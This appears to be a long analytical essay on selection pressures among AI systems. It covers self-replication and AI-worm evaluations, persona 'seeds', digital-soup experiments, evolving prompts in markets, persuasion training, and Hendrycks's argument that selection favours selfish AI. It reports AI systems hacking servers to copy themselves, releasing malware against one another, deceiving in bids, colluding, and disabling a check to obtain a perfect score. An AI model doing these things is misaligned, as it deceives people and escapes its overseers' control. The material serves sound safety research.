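People can also carry text from one model to another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that appeared in large numbers from the spring of 2025, mostly in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The personas talked about being conscious and often used mystical language about spirals. Users then posted the personas' writings online, including prompts that would bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez calls these prompts "seeds".

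The persona can spread without access to any computer. One user's chatbot writes the seed, the user publishes it, another user pastes it into a new conversation, and the persona reappears. Lopez calls the personas parasitic because many of the users seemed to be harmed, some by losing touch with reality. A seed spreads if readers find the result moving enough to post the seed again, whatever caused the model to write it, so the personas don't need to plan any of this.

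Lopez's evidence consists of public posts. Nobody knows how many users met such a persona and posted nothing, so the size of the problem is uncertain and there is no estimate of R. Thousands of people were also having similar conversations with the same model, which could have produced much the same persona in each of them without any copying. Her account therefore establishes that users were publishing the seeds, but not that the seeds caused most of the cases. To test that, someone would have to measure how often the persona appears with a seed and without one.

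### How well AI systems can copy themselves

Self-replication is harder than passing on a paragraph of text. A model needs another machine, and it has to copy its weights and its harness (the software that lets it use tools) there and get the copy running. Researchers have tested how well models can do this, and the tests differ mainly in how much of the work the researchers did beforehand.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which each model had access to the target machine from the start and was told to replicate itself, but not how. A trial counted as a success if the copied model and its harness both ran and answered queries independently of the original. Of the 32 systems tested, with ten trials each, 11 could replicate themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with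 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The trials ran in software containers on a single physical server, so no copy crossed a real network. The same group at Fudan University had reported successes with two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), and replication there sometimes took more than thirty steps.

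*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills needed for self-replication: acquiring resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up copies and keeping those copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. The institute reports that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and keep access. It adds that even a model that passed every part might still fail to combine them. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

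In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-replication together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) prompted each agent to break into a named server and install a working copy of a model there. No human helped after that. The server was on an isolated network and ran a web application with one deliberately simple security flaw.

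| Model that did the work | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

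The two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so these models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well a strong model can spread a weaker one. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline figures, which is reasonable for measuring ability, since people can train the refusals out of an openly published model. The number of runs is small, so the success rates are uncertain. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 47%.

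Breaking into the server was seldom the hardest part. In runs where it did not refuse, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server 64% of the time, but went on to find the model files it was supposed to copy only 26% of the time. A better harness might therefore raise the success rate considerably without any change to the model.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. The success rate fell from 19% for the first step to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, but each step had a different target, so the decline does not show that the copies were getting worse. Separately, the team started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and had to find a new flaw each time. The team had set up all four machines and pointed each at the next.

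Guan and colleagues released an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. They did this 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Only machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) held a copy of the language model. The others ran the rest of the worm and sent their queries to a machine that had the model. The harness included ready-made tools for transferring and installing the worm, so the copying is less impressive than in Palisade's test. It is more worrying that the worm read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Patching a single flaw would not stop such a worm, because it can look for another way in.

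### Anthropic's warning about cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic warned that copies might soon be able to run without powerful servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think small models may be months away from being able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect the number of copies to double within days, and there would be no central point from which to shut them off.

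The evidence comes from separate tests. A 9-billion-parameter model set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware. A 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 400-token answer (roughly 300 words) takes 17 minutes.

The third test is the closest to self-replication. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a model called GLM-5.2 had to spread a smaller model through eight simulated devices that the researchers had left open to intrusion. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on each device it reached. It therefore did not copy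 itself, and the installed model could not have continued spreading alone. None of the other openly published models in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

Zhou and Freeman project that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection relies on an index of general capability, which may be a poor guide to when small models will be able to string the steps together. They can already do many of the steps individually. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the results are also an upper bound because the entrances were unlocked, and he quotes the paper's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

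Outside experts disagreed about how much the work proves. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found it technically interesting but told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw the scenario as a possibility worth studying rather than a prediction. Ji's description seems fairer on the published evidence, since each component works somewhere but nobody has shown a small model doing all of it.

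### Whether systems copy themselves without orders

In nearly all these tests, people told the system to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the propensity to try, and report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), however, Boxuan Zhang and colleagues put models in control of a group of servers and under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate.

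In 2026, Anthropic gave three instances of one Claude model conflicting jobs. Each had to rewrite the same shared program in a different programming language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents ended up releasing self-copying malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the experiment to resemble behavior it had already seen in real use.

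Nobody had asked for malware, but the agents probably released it to finish their work, so the copying served a goal. The case still shows that an ordinary assignment can lead to self-copying code. Once such code exists, its further spread depends on R, whatever the agents that wrote it were trying to do.

### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle to copying is the size of the weights. Those of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them would take 16 minutes over a data-center connection of one gigabit per second, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. An agent can sometimes avoid the transfer by downloading the same model from a public website, as some agents in Palisade's test did without any suggestion from the researchers. This works only for models with published weights. A system such as Claude would first have to get its weights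 out of its developer's computers.

The copy then needs hardware that can run it. Qwen3.5-122B requires two H100s, data-center GPUs that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, while Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older GPU, at $1 to $2. A worm that runs on stolen computing power has no rental cost, but it still has to find suitable machines. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle today is probably finding servers that have such GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are insecure enough to break into, a step their own test skipped.

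Models small enough for cheap hardware are much less reliable. Saxton installed one with a billion parameters on the small computer that controls part of his house and gave it a list of three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Models also run slowly on cheap hardware. Anthropic estimated that, on its television boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new copy and the larger model would need 71 to 150 hours. Even at the fastest of these speeds, a copy must survive more than 28 hours on average for R to exceed 1, assuming it finds each new device at once.

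Tom's Hardware correctly calculates that infecting two million devices at this pace would take about 6,300 years of agent time, but a growing population of copies works in parallel. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become two million in 21 doublings, or about nine weeks. The article's stronger objection is that, by Anthropic's own estimate, a fleet of this size would have about as much computing power for AI as 40 H100s, which a company can rent. Such a fleet could still flood websites with traffic, as networks of hijacked devices running ordinary code already do.

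Detection should also be easier than for an ordinary worm, because moving and running a large model produces heavy network traffic and GPU load. Air and colleagues point out that such activity is normal in many data centers, and that their agents used several transfer methods. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, whereas one replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

A low success rate is not much protection by itself. R is the number of attempts a copy makes before removal multiplied by its chance of success. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. At a success rate of 6%, the lowest in Palisade's chain, it would leave about 14 new copies. In practice, the supply of poorly defended servers with GPUs would run out long before that, and well-defended servers would be harder to enter than the ones in the test. For now, the scarcity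 of targets therefore protects people better than the models' failures do, but that protection will weaken as capable models get smaller.

### From removal to selection

People rarely find every unwanted copy, and if some are harder to find than others, each incomplete clean-up selects for those copies.

Farmers had run into this problem by 1914, when the entomologist A. L. Melander asked in an article whether insects could become resistant to sprays. Scale insects in some Washington State orchards had survived a treatment that killed them elsewhere. A spray can make a population more resistant without making any individual insect tougher, because it kills the susceptible insects and the survivors produce the next generation.

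Suppose 10,000 unwanted agents are running and ten of them are hard to find. Each clean-up removes 90% of the ordinary agents but only half of the hard-to-find ones, and the survivors triple in number before the next clean-up. With each cycle, the number of ordinary agents therefore shrinks to $0.1\times3=0.3$ times its previous size, while the number of hard-to-find agents grows to $0.5\times3=1.5$ times its previous size.

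| Clean-ups so far | Ordinary agents | Hard-to-find agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2,997 | 15 | 3,012 |
| 4 | 81 | 51 | 132 |
| 5 | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 577 | 577 |
| 17 | 0 | 9,853 | 9,853 |

After five clean-ups the total has fallen by 99%, and an administrator who counted only the total would think the problem was almost solved. But three-quarters of the remaining agents are now hard to find, and the total never falls again. After 17 clean-ups the total is nearly back to where it began, and the same method removes only half of the agents. A method that caught more than two-thirds of the hard-to-find agents each time would have eliminated both groups.

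The example assumes that an agent's copies are as hard to find as the agent itself, which may not be true of AI worms. In Palisade's test, every copy had a somewhat different set-up, and the agents chose their own methods each time. A copy that escaped notice because of an unusual set-up might therefore not produce others like it.

Memory could supply the missing heredity. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes from each generation to the next, and its success rate at setting up copies rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The improvement came from learning, and nobody was removing copies. If people started removing them, notes that happened to contain a good way of avoiding detection would survive more often and pass to more successors. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack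 internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also considers a swarm of different models on different hardware a more realistic worst case than a single model. Such a swarm would start with plenty of variation, and each model's weights would pass to its copies intact.

A variant can also be hard to remove because people want to keep it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Most of them probably liked its manner, and nothing suggests that the personas Lopez described caused the reversal. But users' attachment kept GPT-4o in use when OpenAI had meant to withdraw it, and the model didn't need to evade removal.

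## Experiments with competing programs and AI agents

The hard-to-find agents in that example are hypothetical, but researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, have watched real programs compete for decades. More recently, researchers have put language models under similar pressure, and the models' behavior has often changed for the worse. Selection caused only some of these changes. In other experiments, researchers retrained a model or an agent rewrote its own instructions, and no population evolved.

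### Small programs that copy themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote one self-copying program and released it into a simulated world called Tierra. Mutations altered its descendants, and according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), some became parasites or symbionts of other programs. Ray had not written a parasite, and Tierra had no rule that rewarded parasitism. A similar system called Avida gives extra running time to programs that perform calculations, so its experimenters partly decide which traits are favored.

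Ray had to supply the first self-replicating program, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could arise on its own. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result back into two. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The researchers did not score the programs or copy any themselves, yet self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

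When the researchers stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, takeovers had occurred in only three, so the random starting programs seldom included a self-replicator that could spread. Switching off background mutations made little difference to the longer runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. But the result depended on the programming language. No self-replicator appeared by itself in a language called SUBLEQ, where the shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes.

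Two of the researchers have since helped to revise that conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect a self-replicator only after it had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether each program copied itself by running it with random partners. On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first self-replicator appeared. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million, but drawing programs in which half of the bytes were valid instructions took only 450,000. Interaction was therefore no better at creating self-replicators than well-chosen random sampling. Self-replicators still needed interaction to spread, because they copy themselves onto other programs.

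People already copy AI models and prompts every day, so what happens after copying begins is more relevant to AI than the stage these two papers disagree about. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, into 32 groups and gave each group its own polynomial to calculate. A program that got three test inputs right raised its chance of interacting with another program from 30% to as much as 100%. An interaction was only an opportunity to copy itself, and if a program could solve its task but not copy itself, others soon overwrote it.

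The earliest successful self-replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell. It recovered only when a more compact self-replicator took over, which used just a few bytes for copying and left the rest free for calculation. For a time, selection made the population worse at its assigned tasks even though the experimenters were rewarding programs for solving them.

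Cicala and colleagues also reduced the reward for programs that took many steps to pass the test. Programs then evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some stopped early only during the test. They had evolved to respond to the value in one of the processor's registers, a small store for a single number. During the test, this register held the input, which was above zero fifteen times out of sixteen, but it always held zero when two programs met. The programs still gave correct answers, so they misled nobody. A 32-byte program does not understand tests, so a developer who finds an AI system behaving differently under test cannot conclude from this alone that the system knows what a test is.

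These programs are very different from language models. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up nearly two billion times as much space as a 64-byte program, and no plausible amount of random mixing would produce them. A language model also starts with everything it learned from human writing, including how people cheat and how they cooperate. The soups still show that selection can produce parasites and test-dependent behavior without a designer or a mind. Finding out how often it would do so among AI agents requires experiments on the agents themselves.

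### Evolving prompts in a simulated market

The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is the clearest case so far of selection acting on language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed from round to round.

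Agents started with 1,000 credits and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 credits for each wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other had no fines but charged one credit per output token. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The researchers' program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" for a new agent. The Claude that rewrote the prompts knew no more about the payment rules or the results than the agents did.

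The starting agents lost money in both markets. Where errors cost money, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the starting agents were right only 37% of the time. Where tokens cost money, an agent could afford 100 tokens per answer, and the starting agents used 309. At that rate, an agent goes bankrupt in its fifth round.

A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of prompts from other randomly chosen agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

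| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end (of 20) | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |

By the end, prompts in the market with fines included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while some in the token market included "Do not write a single word". Accuracy collapsed in the token market because accuracy is correlated with token use. This correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral runs as in the markets, so it comes from the model, not the payment rules.

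The neutral condition matters because a population can change without selection. If Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, accuracy will rise over the rounds no matter which prompts survive. In the Price equation, this mutation bias belongs to the transmission term. Accuracy did rise in the neutral runs, from 38% to 67%. The rise was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after the researchers corrected for twelve such tests (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, this does not show that the bias is zero, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule it out.

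If the bias is real, as much as half of the improvement in the market with fines might have come from the rewriting, because accuracy rose 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral runs. The true share is probably smaller, because this market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, so Claude rewrote fewer prompts than in the neutral runs. In the token market, the bias would have worked against selection. Accuracy there fell 27 points, from 37% to 10%, but ended 57 points below the neutral runs, so selection may have been stronger than the fall suggests.

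Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the market with fines, because the final figure of 443 did not differ significantly from the neutral figure of 383.

The family trees of the prompts add separate evidence. In a typical neutral run, random removal alone wiped out the descendants of about thirteen of the twenty founders. The token market replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate, 1.99 a round, but in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. The agents in the token market had not finished adapting when the runs ended. They still used 160 tokens per answer on average, which lost them 60 credits a round.

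Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that such evolution can happen. They used one model and one kind of task, and after a pilot they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction. The agents could not talk, trade or set prices. The two markets differed in two rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either one. The least realistic feature is probably that any answer at all was paid 100 credits, so the result applies mainly to work that people cannot or do not bother to check.

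### When agents know the rules

Two years before the market experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes combined selection with planning in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a donor game, in which a player can give up some of its own resources to benefit another. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a design with ten generations, in which the top half of the agents survived each generation and new agents devised their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors.

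Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o, even though the game and the rule for survival were the same. These results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that competition makes AI agents more selfish or more cooperative.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule out mutation bias, meaning that a model might become more or less generous each time it turns old advice into a new strategy, even without selection. A control run with randomly chosen survivors would have helped to separate the two effects.

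Harsh conditions can change behavior even when nothing passes from one generation to the next. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a simulated world where they needed food to survive. The agents completed 11 or 12 trades when food needs were low, 29 when they were moderate and 8 when they were high. Many agents died, but in these games the survivors had no offspring and every game started afresh, so the differences came from how the model responded to scarcity and how long the agents lived. Most settings had only one run, so the peak at 29 may be due to chance.

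### Training a model to win over an audience

Selection can also act on what a model writes, while training changes the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about real news articles.

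For each item, the model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the trained models' messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content. The table shows some results for text feedback.

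| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
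| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in each of two models. Nine of the ten rates rose under both training methods, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even though its posts became more popular.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama made the 4.9% gain, while the increase in disinformation came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with the same training method. The percentages are also relative. Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is still serious. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products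 about 50% more often than before, but its win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a point.

The improvement in persuasion carried over to human readers in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

In this experiment, the simulated audience selected between messages, and training made a single model write messages more like the chosen ones. No population of models evolved. Unlike prompts that evolve in use, a trained model stops changing once training ends, so its developer can test it before release.

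### Agents that revise themselves

An agent can also change its own behavior without training or selection. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six leading models bid for contracts in fifty invented scenarios. Each bidder was given its true abilities and costs. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' claims, while an auditor, also GPT-4o, had the true information and counted the false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

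When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, this single revision raised the models' win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns containing deception rose for every model, by 12 to 20 percentage points. But even before the revision, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. The experiment is therefore evidence that revision increased deception, but it provides little evidence about whether honest agents would become deceptive.

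Ying and colleagues go further and call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", biologists' term for a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. The agents revised their instructions only once, which cannot test this claim because no honest minority had a chance to spread through a population of deceivers. Ying and colleagues also argue that deception transfers better to new situations. Agents that had revised their instructions with deception as a guide won every contract in nine unfamiliar scenarios when they ran on Gemini or Qwen, whereas Qwen agents guided towards honesty won 67%. Nine scenarios is a small sample, and the agents guided towards honesty were still deceptive in about 40% of their turns. Those running on Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session.

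These agents also differed from the programs in the market because they left notes on their reasoning. When they revised freely, agents running on Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns. They had worked out for themselves that deception was a means to their ends, so it does not count as unintended.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that more closely parallels the market. Models could solve math problems either directly, for a deduction of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, for a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool on a problem the model could already solve therefore lost half a unit. On a hard problem, the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

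Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, the small open model Qwen3-4B, and two versions of Qwen that they had trained to use the tool. They trained one version with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which learns from scores. The models first worked through up to five easy problems, with a record of their earlier choices and rewards, and then attempted hard ones.

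| Model | Tool use on hard problems, after no easy problems and after five | Accuracy on hard problems, after no easy problems and after five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59%, 47% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45%, 25% | 55%, 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59%, 29% | 62%, 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57%, 17% | 59%, 45% |

The versions trained to use the tool began with the highest accuracy and ended slightly below the untrained Qwen. Accuracy varied in between (the DPO version fell to 43% after two easy problems and was back at 52% after three), so the final order may be partly due to chance. The fall in tool use is clearer. As in the token market, agents gave up a step that used extra resources but that they needed to get hard problems right. But nobody copied or removed any agents here, and the weights stayed the same. The record in the models' context misled them, and deleting it would probably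 reverse the effect. This would not work in the token market, because its agents had no memory to delete.

Han and colleagues also studied how misbehavior spreads by example. Eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and could see what the others had done and earned. In one version, colluders' capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did. The other agents' capital did not change. With this threshold, 77% of agents without training against collusion colluded at first, as did 57% of those trained against it with DPO and 36% of those trained with GRPO. Collusion then increased over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough for a gain, but early failures made agents less likely to collude when six or eight were needed.

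A rough calculation helps explain why the training gave so little lasting protection. If agents decide independently and each colludes 36% of the time, a colluder finds the three partners it needs in 48% of rounds and almost breaks even. If each colludes 57% of the time, a colluder finds them in 87% of rounds and gains about 15% a round on average. Training that leaves collusion near the break-even point can fail after one or two encouraging examples.

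Imitation of this kind can amount to selection. Hendrycks defines heredity broadly enough to include imitation, and when agents copy strategies because they succeeded, those strategies spread more than ones that failed. But an agent that sees six others colluding can also work out that it would benefit from joining them. The experiment does not show whether agents were copying or reasoning this way, so it is weaker evidence of selection than the simulated market is.

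The Darwin Gödel Machine combines selection with self-revision. Lo and Zhao describe its agents as keeping successful changes to their code for later generations. An AI system made the edit that removed the markers for made-up tool use and gave one agent a perfect score. Because the process selects by score, it would have helped this edit survive. This single case does not show that cheating spread through the population. To find out how much selection adds, researchers could keep some agents at random, as in the neutral market, and count how often their descendants disable the check.

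### Harsh rules and short runs

Short experiments with few agents can reveal only strong selection. The simulated market ran for 25 rounds, the donor game ran for ten generations, and the bidding agents revised themselves once. Even with a 10% advantage, the corner-cutters in the invented firm needed about 48 rounds to reach half of the population. In a market of twenty agents, chance in which agents go bankrupt or get copied could easily hide such an advantage for all 25 rounds. A company that ran a similar trial and saw no change would have little reason to feel safe, because its agents might work for thousands of rounds.

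The tasks were also simpler than most paid work. A wrong product has one cause and one consequence, and a sales pitch takes only a paragraph. In a software project that lasts months, a careless step might go unnoticed until long after the agent responsible had been copied for its apparent success, so selection would favor carelessness. Selection would work against carelessness if a colleague caught the mistake the same afternoon. None of these experiments measured how long real errors take to be discovered.

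In every experiment with language models, the researchers decided what counted as success. These experiments can show what happens in a market that rewards wrong answers, but not how common such markets are. The soup of random programs had no such criterion, but its programs are the least like AI agents of all the systems studied. None of these studies let language-model agents copy themselves and compete without a standard set by the experimenters, so the evidence on AI comes from breeder settings and from single systems that changed through training or revision.

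Pilgrim and colleagues suggest next testing a market that charges for both tokens and errors, which would be more realistic. Their existing results allow a rough guess at the outcome. The careful agents that evolved under fines used 283 more tokens per answer than the silent ones, and they were wrong 6% of the time instead of 90%. At one credit per token, the careful agents would be more profitable only if each error cost more than about 340 credits, over three times what the customer paid for the answer.

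## Does selection favour AIs that harm people?

The agents in the simulated market became careful when errors cost money and careless when words did, so the payment rules decided which way selection pushed. Hendrycks argues that competition outside the laboratory will push mostly one way, towards AI systems that spread at people's expense. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection will act on them.
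2. Competition among companies and among states will make selection strong, perhaps strong enough to overcome people's efforts to keep AI safe.
3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, which he defines by its effects and not by any motive behind it.
4. The mechanisms that make people altruistic towards one another will probably fail between AIs and humans.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore have little regard for human interests.

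Hendrycks illustrates this with a hypothetical story. Companies give their agents open-ended goals along with side-constraints, which are rules about what the agents must not do. One company forbids its agents to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival forbids only getting caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they generally do better and spread. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first, but checking costs money, so they stop after months without a correction. Agents that are awkward to switch off stay in use longer. Eventually AIs design their own successors, and the first designers' intentions no longer matter.

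In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AIs follow from this. Most of the dispute is about the steps between the conditions and that conclusion.

### How hard selection pushes, and which way

Hendrycks supports his claim about competition with the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing millions of games against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models, which learn from text, then acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated, some of them dangerous. At each step developers gained performance and gave up some understanding and control. This shows that developers will make such a trade, but it is weaker evidence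 that competition drives them to make it, because a company without rivals might also have abandoned a method that could only play chess.

Competition also needs a direction. The selection term of the Price equation is a product of three quantities:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}=\rho\times\sigma_z\times\frac{\sigma_w}{\bar w}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the number of copies and the trait, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_z$ are their respective standard deviations, which measure how widely each varies. Fierce competition makes $\sigma_w$ large, because some systems leave many more copies than others. But only $\rho$ can be negative, so its sign determines whether a trait spreads or declines.

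Suppose a fifth of all agents are ruthless, which makes $\sigma_z$ 0.4, and the standard deviation of the number of copies, $\sigma_w$, is 30% of the average. If the correlation $\rho$ between ruthlessness and success is 0.1, the ruthless share rises by 1.2 percentage points in one round, and if $\rho$ is −0.1, it falls by the same amount. Doubling $\sigma_w$ doubles the change. Hendrycks's evidence that companies compete hard concerns $\sigma_w$, but his conclusion depends on $\rho$ being positive.

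He expects that mainly because ruthless agents have more options, since an agent willing to break the law can still obey it when that works better. Whether the extra options help depends on how often ruthless agents get caught. If an agent that gets caught leaves no copies, then, as with the corrected copies at the invented firm, a 10% advantage disappears once people catch more than about 9% of the ruthless agents, and a 50% advantage disappears once they catch a third. The extra options are also less useful to an agent that misjudges its chances, and they become a handicap if customers can recognize ruthless agents and refuse to hire them.

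The economist Tyler Cowen thinks Hendrycks should have worked through questions like these before drawing such extreme conclusions. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he notes that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80%, and asks why the arguments for it are only verbal when evolutionary biology has so many formal models. Cowen wants a model to include two simple facts. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant.

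The second is that people can offer AIs what economists call principal-agent contracts. The principal cannot watch the agent's work, so it ties the agent's pay to results. If the agent doesn't mind risk, such a contract can in theory work perfectly. For example, the agent might pay a fixed fee and keep everything it earns beyond that, so that it bears the full loss from its own carelessness. Agents that dislike risk will shirk to some extent, though often not enough to make them useless. If they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which would select against them.

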